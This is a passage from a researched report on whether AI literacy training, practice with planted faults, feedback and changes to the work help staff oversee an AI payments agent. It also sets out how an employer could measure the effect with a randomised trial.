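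A better target for training is the 28 silent defects that participants missed because they checked only in a general way or tested for the wrong fault. They were willing to check and had time, but they didn't know what to look for. If a course had taught them the right test for every task, and they had applied it perfectly, they would have fixed 56 of the 71 silent defects instead of 28.

That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the course designer knows every fault in advance. The test that exposes a missing refund doesn't show that the agent has merged two back-to-back classes. An accounts team is better placed because many of its errors recur. A short course could teach clerks a quick test for each, such as searching for earlier payments of the same amount. It would help less with a kind of error that nobody at the company has seen before.

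How well an overseer knows the subject depends mostly on whom the company assigns. A clerk who has handled invoices for ten years may need only a short lesson on the agent before overseeing its work on invoices. Someone who doesn't know what a normal invoice looks like will struggle to recognise a bad one, even if they understand language models very well.

A clerk usually can't redesign the approval screen or reduce the number of payments, but their manager may be able to do both, for example by displaying each supplier's past payments or asking for fewer approvals. A course could therefore have more effect on oversight if the people who set up the agent also took it and it covered setup as well as use.

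## Practice, feedback and working conditions compared with courses

Most of the courses described so far were short, and people mainly watched, listened or read. Their weak results could mean that training in general does little to improve oversight, or only that short, passive courses do little. In more demanding programmes, people practise on realistic faults, copy a skilled colleague or get feedback on how well they did. Employers can also change working conditions instead of training staff, for example by changing what staff see on screen, how much they have to check and what they can stop.

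### Practising on a machine that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people about a machine's failures with letting them experience some. Twenty-four engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also look up tank levels and gas flows to check for themselves, but two side tasks kept them busy.

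All the students first spent a session learning to find faults by hand. The researchers then warned them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it, much as an AI literacy course would. During practice, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students, who also got feedback on how well they had detected faults. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, then missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

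| What students did in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but the first difference is too large to put down to chance. Most students who received only the warning were unprepared for a silent failure, but after one such failure in the test they did almost as well as the others. In the simulation, a missed fault soon pushed the readings out of range, so students could discover their mistake. But a duplicate payment may go unnoticed for months, and a clerk who never hears about it can't learn from it.

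Practice with missed alarms did not protect students against a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, students who encountered wrong diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure. For example, a clerk who has practised only on altered bank details may still overlook a duplicate invoice.

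More checking did not always help either, as about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with the spacecraft experiment, in which practice greatly reduced one kind of error without eliminating it. The test took place on the same day as the practice, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts.

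### Hands-on safety training

Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006), in *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods*, combined 95 studies of workplace safety training, covering 20,991 people. They concluded that training generally works better when it involves demonstrations, plenty of practice and dialogue, and saw this as a challenge to the growing use of passive computer-based courses.

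Their results for behaviour are less clear. Robson (2010), in *Systematic literature review on the effectiveness of OHS training and education*, breaks down the results of the studies with a comparison group. Effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers are improvements. An effect of 0.2 is about the difference in average height between 15- and 16-year-old girls, and 0.8 is about the difference between 13- and 18-year-old girls.

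| Type of training | Knowledge | Behaviour | Accidents, illness and injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures, leaflets and videos | 0.58 | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| Interactive instruction and feedback | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Demonstrations and hands-on practice | 1.27 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

On average, hands-on training taught people about twice as much as lectures did, but the two changed behaviour by nearly the same amount. Hands-on training was also associated with fewer accidents and illnesses. Perhaps practice improved safe behaviour in ways that the behaviour measures missed. But these averages come from different studies, with different workers and hazards, so the training method may not explain the differences.

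Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, used a stricter standard, including only randomised trials. Six of reasonable quality measured behaviour, and the median effect was large, at 1.09 standard deviations. Five measured health, and the median effect was practically zero, at −0.04. Only three trials of reasonable quality compared the effects of more and less engaging training on behaviour, and the median difference was 0.06. All three tested a single session, two of them on hearing protection, so they can't rule out a benefit from longer practice.

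These trials are evidence that short courses can change behaviour. Of the 34 programmes for which Robson and colleagues could count the sessions, 23 had only one. But the behaviours were mostly things like adjusting a desk, protecting the skin or taking precautions against infected blood. People knew what to do and could do it every day. Unlike searching for earlier payments of the same amount, noticing when an agent has misunderstood something is not this kind of task. Three of the six trials also relied on questionnaires to measure behaviour.

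Repetition may matter more than how lively a single session is. In one trial, some nursing students attended seven sessions on skin care over three years, with group exercises and individual feedback, while others got an information sheet. The sessions improved skin health by 0.60 standard deviations, far more than the typical health effect. This is only one trial, and the students who attended the sessions also had much more teaching than the others.

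*Hands-On Training Effective in Dangerous Work Environments* (EHS Today, 2011) describes a later analysis of 113 studies, which suggests that hands-on training did most for safe behaviour in very hazardous jobs, but less engaging training could work just as well in safer ones. An employer might therefore reserve intensive practice for staff who approve the largest payments.

### Demonstrating the skill and supporting its use

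In behaviour modelling, a trainer describes a skill, shows someone doing it well, lets trainees practise, gives them feedback, and takes steps to help them use the skill at work. QIC-WD's *Behavior Modeling Training* summarises a 2005 meta-analysis by Paul Taylor and colleagues, who found large effects on knowledge and skills but only modest ones on behaviour at work. The gap between learning and use therefore occurs in training with practice and feedback as well as in passive courses.

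Several features of training were associated with more use of the skills at work. Trainees who knew the job did better when they wrote their own practice scenarios. Showing mistakes as well as good examples made the rules harder to learn but improved transfer to work, at least for skills that people have to adapt to different situations. Trainees also used the skills more if they set goals, if using the skills had consequences (for example, in an appraisal) and if their supervisors took the training too.

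In the accounts team, an experienced clerk could demonstrate how to trace a suspicious invoice, then show a search that looks thorough but misses a duplicate. The other clerks would practise on cases from last month's invoices. Their manager would also attend, so they would know why a clerk might need ten minutes to check one payment.

A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Blume and colleagues pooled 89 studies of training transfer. People used their training more if they had higher cognitive ability, were conscientious and motivated, and worked in a supportive environment. The links looked stronger when the same people reported on support and transfer at the same time, so some of the apparent benefit of support may come from the method of measurement. Still, a manager can change the support given to clerks much more easily than their conscientiousness.

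People also need chances to use a skill. If two of the ten wrong payments each week are duplicates, and the twelve clerks share the work equally, each clerk sees a duplicate about once every six weeks. A clerk who misses one and never finds out may go three months between catching one duplicate and the next.

### Feedback on people's own work

Hospitals and clinics often try to improve care by measuring what doctors do and showing them the results. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 review of 292 randomised trials, is the best evidence on whether this works. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback and measured yes-or-no outcomes, the median gain in recommended practice was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of results ranged from 0.0 to 8.6 points. The average gain, which gives more weight to larger trials, was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

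Feedback therefore doesn't look clearly better than a course. In Cochrane's review of medical courses, the median gain was 4.0 points and the average was 6.8. The two reviews cover different trials, and more than half of the feedback groups also received education, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. But they suggest that an employer who replaces a course with feedback should expect a modest improvement. With a gain of 2.7 points, the accounts team would catch about 14 more wrong payments a year.

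The details seem to matter a lot. Effects were larger when doctors:

- had more room to improve;
- saw their own results and not just their team's;
- could compare themselves with top performers;
- got the feedback from a respected colleague they knew;
- received a specific plan for improvement.

Effects were unexpectedly smaller in trials that repeated the feedback. This is a comparison between trials, so researchers may have repeated the feedback where practice was hardest to change. But it is a reason to be careful about assuming that weekly feedback must work better than yearly feedback.

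Feedback might do more for people who oversee agents, because they often have no other way to learn what they missed. In one experiment, programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, which is encouraging, but the experiment had no comparison group.

### Changing the work

Robson recommends that workplaces with a safety problem consider more than training. Safety specialists traditionally prefer to remove a hazard or find an engineering solution. An accounts department can do the same by using ordinary software to block any payment that repeats a supplier, amount and invoice number. This would stop the simplest duplicates however tired or badly trained the clerks were, but would miss a duplicate if the agent had misread the invoice number.

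Mitchell and colleagues list many other ways to help people oversee agents, mostly adapted from research on older kinds of automation. They argue for these measures but do not test them, so the supporting evidence is often indirect.

**Prompts at the moment of decision.** An on-screen warning reaches a clerk during the decision, whereas a lesson may be months old. In the phishing trial where the lesson did harm, banners on fake emails cut clicks by about two-thirds. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up trial in Pakistan, tests prompts on doctors who have had at least 10 hours of training in using language models. All of them see recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contain planted errors. Half of the doctors also see ChatGPT's average accuracy on medical tests and a coloured signal based on three language models'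 average confidence in each recommendation. The signal is green at 100% confidence, red below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange in between.

The trial's registry listing of 31 March 2026 gave a target of 50 doctors and described the trial as still recruiting. It reported no result, so it is not evidence that the prompts work. If all three models make the same mistake, a green signal could make a doctor more likely to accept it. The trial also combines the signal with the accuracy figure, so it can't measure their separate effects.

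**Independent judgement.** An employer can require overseers to record their own answer before they see the agent's. For example, a clerk might look up and enter the supplier's bank details before seeing which account the agent chose. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, but it is slow. At three minutes a payment, the team would need 50 hours a week to check all 1,000 payments this way, but only two hours for the 40 riskiest. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, so staff may look for ways around the extra step.

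*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was strong or weak, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops recorded participants' experiences but did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

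The accounts team could similarly review only the 150 payments with new bank details, large amounts or a close match to an earlier invoice. In a 20-hour week of checking, clerks would then have eight minutes for each payment instead of 72 seconds. But if those 150 payments contained only seven of the ten errors, even perfect clerks would miss the other three, so the gain depends on how well the company chooses what to review. Auditing a random sample of the remaining payments would help the company find out which errors it is missing.

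Workload limits such as breaks, task rotation and shared shifts can keep overseers fresher. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, to keep the skills they need to judge the AI's work. All of this takes time from checking or from other work. Rotation spreads 83 hours of checking among more people but doesn't reduce the total, so a company that won't pay for those hours has to send fewer payments for review or let the agent do less.

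**Authority to stop the agent.** Faas and colleagues, citing Sterz and others, write that besides knowledge, an overseer needs the power to intervene, control over their own actions (which fatigue can weaken) and the right intentions. Article 26 of the AI Act will also require authority and support for overseers of high-risk systems, but any employer can provide both now.

Formal permission to stop a payment has little effect if the clerk's appraisal depends on how many payments go out on time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. The drawback is more false alarms. If clerks felt free to hold another 5% of sound payments, they would stop about 50 more a week and spend about four hours clearing them.

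### Two programmes for the accounts team

Suppose the company is choosing between a one-hour annual course and a programme of practice. In the programme, a senior clerk plants twelve wrong payments in the queue each week, one for each member of the team. The faults rotate through five kinds, so each clerk meets every kind about ten times a year. The software stops these payments from leaving the bank, even if a clerk approves them. Each clerk learns the same day whether they caught the fault and which check would have exposed it. Once a month, the whole team spends 20 minutes working through difficult cases, including sound payments they stopped by mistake.

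| | Annual course | Practice programme |
|---|---|---|
| What clerks do | Watch videos and take a quiz | Review planted faults during normal work and discuss difficult cases |
| When they find out about a mistake | During the quiz | The same day |
| Time per week for the whole team | 14 minutes on average | About 4.5 hours |
| Time per year for the whole team | 12 hours | 235 hours |

The 4.5 hours a week consist of one hour reviewing the planted payments, 36 minutes of feedback, two hours of preparation and, on average, 55 minutes for the monthly sessions. The programme takes about 20 times as long as the course. If an hour of staff time costs €40, the extra time costs about €8,900 a year.

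If each wrong payment costs €2,000, the practice programme would have to catch four or five more a year than the course to cover this difference. The agent makes about 520 wrong payments a year, so raising the share caught by just under 1 percentage point would be enough. This estimate leaves out the cost of building the software and of any additional sound payments that clerks stop. The financial case for the practice programme is much weaker if the company can usually recover its money, or if the average error is €100.

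No trial has tested this programme, and the phishing research is the best reason to doubt it. Embedded phishing training also plants fakes and gives prompt feedback, but it reduced failures by only 1.7 percentage points at the American hospital and seems to have done harm in another large trial. Clerks have some advantages over the people in those trials because checking payments is part of their job, they would get feedback whether they succeeded or failed, and they couldn't close the page. Even a gain of 1.7 points would cover the cost in this example, but the extra work involved in practice doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

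Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries, and suggest that an overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score better without doing the job better. Clerks might notice that the senior clerk always plants round amounts on Tuesdays. If the results affect their pay, they also have a reason to stop every payment that looks slightly odd. The company should vary the faults and keep individual scores out of appraisals, although this removes the kind of consequences that were associated with better transfer in behaviour modelling.

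### Why defenders would keep the course

Practice builds on basic knowledge. Telling a clerk that they missed a duplicate payment does little good if they don't know where to find old payments, or if they believe the agent's written explanation proves it has checked them. The spacecraft experiment supports this argument for courses, because every student received hours of instruction before practising with failures. It shows what practice adds to instruction, but it does not show that practice can replace instruction. In the trials of feedback for doctors, feedback also had larger effects when it came with more kinds of support.

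This is a good argument for starting a programme with a course, but a weaker one for repeating the same introduction every year to people who already know it. After the first year, the accounts team could spend that hour on the faults it missed most often.

Small firms have a stronger objection to the more demanding programmes. If a shop's agent makes 30 payments a week with the same 1% error rate, about 16 payments a year will be wrong. That is too few to justify 4.5 hours of practice a week, and the shop may have nobody who can safely plant a fake payment. An hour's course may be all the formal training it can provide.

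The shop can still improve oversight cheaply. The owner can switch on the payment software's duplicate check, ring suppliers before accepting new bank details, and spend ten minutes going over each real mistake with the bookkeeper. The owner can also tell the bookkeeper that holding a doubtful payment until the next day will never count against them.

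## How to measure whether a course improves oversight

An employer can record who finished a course, how they scored on a test, or how many of the agent's faults they caught afterwards. Suppose all twelve clerks in the accounts team finish the course and average 85% on its quiz. The completion list shows that they had a chance to learn, though some may have clicked through without reading. Their quiz scores show what they could answer that day, when the subject was fresh and they knew they were being marked. Neither measure shows whether the clerks now catch more wrong payments.

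The number of faults staff catch is the only direct evidence of better oversight, but a company rarely knows how many real faults there were. If the agent makes ten wrong payments, the clerks catch six, and only one of the other four is discovered later, the company will think the team caught six out of seven. Planting harmless faults avoids this problem because the company knows how many it planted.

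### Ready-made tests

Most employers would rather buy a test than plant faults. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales. People rate themselves on 13 of them, and the other three test what people know. Researchers designed most of the scales for the general public or university students, three for secondary schools, one for teachers and none for people who check an AI system's work.

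The scales' developers had usually shown that a scale's questions measure related things. An employer evaluating a course also needs to know whether scores rise when people learn something (responsiveness) and how much they vary by chance (measurement error). Only three scales had any evidence of responsiveness, and nobody had estimated measurement error for any of them. If the accounts team averages 18 out of 30 before a course and 20 after it, the company can't tell how much of the difference comes from learning. Nobody had checked whether the scales work equally well across cultures either, which matters to a firm with offices in several countries.

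Researchers have published better tests since then. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) describes several, including GLAT, a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI. University students' GLAT scores predicted their performance on tasks with an AI system better than their ratings of their own skill did. Another test, AICOS-S, has only 12 questions and comes with comparison scores from 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median was 8.

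Self-ratings are a poor substitute for these tests. Verí pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their AI literacy with their test scores and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.16). The exact number is uncertain because all three studies came from one research programme and the largest reported slightly inconsistent figures, but even 0.16 would be a weak correlation. Questionnaires about what people do may be more useful. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about critical thinking, including how they verify AI output, were also more accurate in a fact-checking task.

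Verí found no validated test that covers everything a person needs to control an agent. The skills not covered include limiting the agent's access to what the task requires, noticing when new information has made its plan obsolete, and independently checking that it did what it reports. The search was targeted, not exhaustive, so it may have missed a test.

*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few tests based on a job, which came from a US Navy training programme. Two groups of 13 trainees took a robotics course with modules on using AI. Afterwards, they did better on the modules' quizzes, but their scores on a general AI literacy test did not clearly rise. The researchers had dropped 17 of the general test's questions for the later group, some because advances in AI had made them outdated, such as one based on the assumption that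 a person could identify a chatbot by using irony.

They also wrote multiple-choice questions set in naval situations. In one, a model predicts landing-gear failures, but the maintenance reports are too vague to show which part failed, and the trainee has to work out how this affects the model. Scores on these questions correlated at 0.61 with how well people trained an image-recognition model, compared with 0.43 for the general test. The general test correlated more strongly with how well they collected a set of images (0.51 against 0.39). Only ten people completed all the tests and tasks, so these differences could easily be due to chance. It still makes sense to base questions on the trainees' own work. A question about a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday suits the accounts team better than one about which research fields belong to AI.

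A work-sample test goes further by having people do a piece of the job with a live AI system. However, someone may pass by pasting in the task and submitting whatever comes back, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls the success rate of the best such shortcut the AI floor. If half of the people who use the shortcut pass a task, that task provides only about a third as much information about a person's skill as one that nobody can pass this way, so the test needs about three times as many tasks.

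Test designers can simulate people who copy to estimate how many would pass. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten would, they need 29 simulated attempts with no passes, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. They have to repeat this whenever the AI model changes. Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing their test commercially, and their evidence so far comes from simulations. Nobody has shown that people who pass the test catch more faults at work.

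### Should certificates wait for better tests?

In August 2026, the think tank interface proposed sorting staff into three cumulative tiers, with stronger evidence for people whose work with AI has larger consequences.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Evidence the employer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Everyone, including contractors | A record of awareness training or something equivalent |
| L1 | People whose job requires them to use AI | Records of training on the systems they use, with written reasons that link it to their roles and risks |
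| L2 | People who operate or oversee high-risk AI systems | A documented assessment of their competence and a record of their oversight assignment, reviewed at least once a year or when the system changes |

This is more useful than a single attendance list, but it has a gap. The payments agent is almost certainly not high-risk under the AI Act, so its supervisors would belong to L1. Their employer would keep training records and a rationale, but would not have to assess whether the supervisors can do the job. An employer worried about losing money should assess them as if they belonged to L2.

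The think tank interface advises against introducing a certificate yet. In its view, training companies have a strong incentive to sell courses that look compliant, and a certificate would make untested courses look rigorous. It wants governments to commission a validated assessment first, working with industry, training providers and researchers. According to interface, no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 calls for. A few short lessons have improved people's judgement in experiments, but those results don't show that an employer's course works. The proposed assessment would measure knowledge and judgement, so employers would still need another way to count the faults their staff catch.

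Small firms can reasonably object that even this is too much. A shop with one bookkeeper can't develop a test, and an annual assessment takes time that the bookkeeper could spend checking payments. If a public body developed the test and offered it free, the shop might need only an hour a year. That is a good reason to develop measures centrally, but it doesn't help a firm deciding on a course today.

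Certificates also help workers when they change jobs. One employer's measurements don't, so a clerk who has become good at checking that company's agent has little to show the next employer. Britain's digital badge is meant to signal competence to any employer, and interface also wants workers to be able to take recognised skills from job to job. A new employer that trusts the badge could skip the introductory training and start with how its own agent fails.

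A badge is useful as long as employers understand what it means. If a manager takes a badge for basic AI skills as proof that a clerk can oversee an agent, the manager may give the clerk too little help and too many payments to check. A badge could reduce this risk by stating what its holder did to earn it, such as attending for 90 minutes, passing a 30-question test or catching 14 of 20 planted faults.

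### A trial with planted faults

Suppose a large company has dozens of accounts teams, each with twelve clerks and an agent that makes 1,000 payments a week. The company randomly assigns half the teams to take the course now and the rest to take it when the trial ends, about nine months later. Assigning whole teams makes it less likely that trained clerks will teach the material to colleagues who haven't taken the course yet. All the teams get the same written guidance on the agent in the meantime. Before the trial starts, the company checks that the delay is consistent with its legal duties.

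Each clerk receives two planted faults a week during two ten-week periods, the first starting one week after the course and the second at six months. Software stops the faulty payments from leaving the bank, as in the practice programme. Half of the faults are of kinds the course covers, such as duplicate invoices, and half are of kinds it doesn't, such as a payment in the wrong currency. If trained clerks catch more of the kinds they studied but no more of the others, the course taught them particular checks without making them better at noticing unfamiliar faults.

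The faults must be equally difficult at both times. Some of the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted were far easier to find than others, and a harder set at six months could look like forgetting. The company can prepare two sets of faults, A and B. Half of the teams in each group get A first and B later, and the rest get B first.

| Measure | What the company records | How to interpret it |
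|---|---|---|
| Detection | Planted faults that clerks flag, and those they put right | A clerk who spots a duplicate but cancels the wrong payment has detected the fault without fixing it |
| False alarms | Sound payments that clerks hold, including some odd-looking ones | If these rise along with detection, clerks may only have become more suspicious |
| Time | Minutes spent on each payment | Extra minutes are a cost, and may explain any gain |
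| Interventions | Whether clerks ask a question, correct a payment, hold it or stop the agent | Asking the right person about an odd payment costs much less than stopping the agent |

Each clerk's sensitivity is calculated from their detection and false-alarm rates, but the usual formula fails if someone catches every fault, because a rate of 100% has no finite position on a bell curve. Peh and colleagues recommend a standard correction, which adds half a fault to the number caught and one to the total. A clerk who catches four out of four then gets a rate of 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Peh and colleagues also advise against scoring speed, because people who submit an AI system's output unread will always be fastest.

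Before the trial starts, the company should choose one main result, such as detection at six months. Otherwise, with four measures, two kinds of fault and two periods, it will probably find something that looks like an improvement but is due to chance. Clerks should not learn which planted faults they missed until the trial is over, or the trial would become a test of practice with feedback.

### Consent, surveillance and vigilance

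Planting faults in people's work deceives them, if only mildly. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gave informed consent, and a university ethics committee approved the study. Consent means less at work, because a clerk may not feel free to refuse a manager. The company should therefore consult staff representatives and tell everyone that test payments will appear during the year, without saying when. Clerks should be able to keep their results out of the analysis, but they should decide before they know which group their team is in. Otherwise, more people might withdraw from one group than from the other.

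The trial also records what each person missed and how fast they worked, which an employer could use to judge individuals. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports project images of weapons and bombs onto X-rays of real bags, both to improve detection and to identify officers who detect too few threats. Many countries require this. Identifying individual officers may be justified when a miss could bring down an aircraft. In an accounts office, an analyst outside the department should hold the individual results and give managers only group averages, so that clerks have no reason to be overly cautious.

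Another problem is that some of the airports' projected images look artificial, and screeners who notice this can spot them without getting better at finding real threats. Planted invoices could have the same weakness.

Planted faults change a reviewer's job by making faults more common, even when they look exactly like real ones. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer did not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in normal work, where cancer was rare, than in the later reading, where half the mammograms showed it. In North American screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired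 basic research in medical image perception*.

With two planted faults per clerk each week, an accounts team would see 34 wrong payments among 1,024, or 3.3% instead of 1%. Planting all 20 faults per clerk in one week would raise the share to about 20%, and the clerks would soon suspect a trap, as one participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did. The comparison between the two groups stays fair because both get the same faults, but both will probably catch a larger share of faults than they would in an ordinary week.

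The extra alertness could also change the measured effect of the course. If planted faults keep untrained clerks alert, a course that mainly improves alertness will seem less effective than it normally is, but it will seem more effective if the faults remind trained clerks to use what they learned. The company could get some idea of how much behaviour had changed by auditing a random sample of ordinary payments before, during and after the planting.

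### How many faults does the trial need?

The number depends mainly on how small an improvement the company wants to be able to detect. A standard formula gives n, the number of planted faults needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 is the share of faults that untrained clerks catch and p2 is the share that trained clerks catch. The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. Because the formula divides by the square of the gain, detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many faults.

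Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or about 40%. That is a reasonable starting rate to assume, although other faults could be much easier or harder to fix. To detect an increase from 40% to 50%, the company needs about 385 planted faults in each group (7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01).

This assumes that every fault is an independent test. But some clerks are better than others, so 20 results from one clerk provide less information than one result from each of 20 clerks. If the correlation between results from the same clerk is 0.05, the company has to multiply the required number of faults by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95.

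Colleagues also resemble each other because they share a manager, a workload and habits, so randomising whole teams raises the figures further. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.01 between results from different clerks on the same team. Even this small correlation raises the multiplier from 1.95 to 4.15, because each clerk has 11 colleagues with 20 faults each.

| Gain from 40% | Independent faults per group | Faults per group at 20 per clerk | Clerks per group | Teams of twelve per group, if the company randomises teams |
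|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 | 750 | 38 | 7 |
| 7 points | 784 | 1,530 | 77 | 14 |
| 2 points | 9,490 | 18,500 | 926 | 165 |

A company with 14 accounts teams could therefore only just detect a 10-point gain, and would do better to include a few more teams because the formula underestimates the number needed when there are so few. To detect a 2-point gain, it would need 330 teams, or nearly 4,000 clerks. A round of planted faults before the course would reduce the number of teams needed, because the company could adjust for how good each team already was, but it would also make the clerks more watchful earlier.

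Each additional fault planted on the same clerk adds less information. With a correlation of 0.05, even an unlimited number of faults per clerk provides no more information than 20 independent ones. Detecting a 2-point gain would then still take at least 475 clerks in each group, before adding the extra clerks needed for randomising teams. Shortening the test to two weeks, with four faults per clerk, would raise the number of clerks needed to detect even a 10-point gain from 38 to 111 per group.

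A single accounts team has almost no chance of learning anything from this kind of trial. If six of its clerks took the course and six waited, the trial could reliably detect only gains of about 25 points or more, and the trained clerks would probably tell the others what they had learned.

The hospital's phishing training reduced failures by 1.7 percentage points. Detecting a gain that small from a 40% starting rate would take about 13,100 independent faults per group, or 1,280 clerks per group with 20 faults each. Most employers don't have 2,560 people doing comparable oversight work, but several employers could run the same trial and combine their results.

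If a company runs a smaller trial and finds no clear difference, the course may still be useful, because a gain too small for the trial to detect can be worth more than a short course costs.
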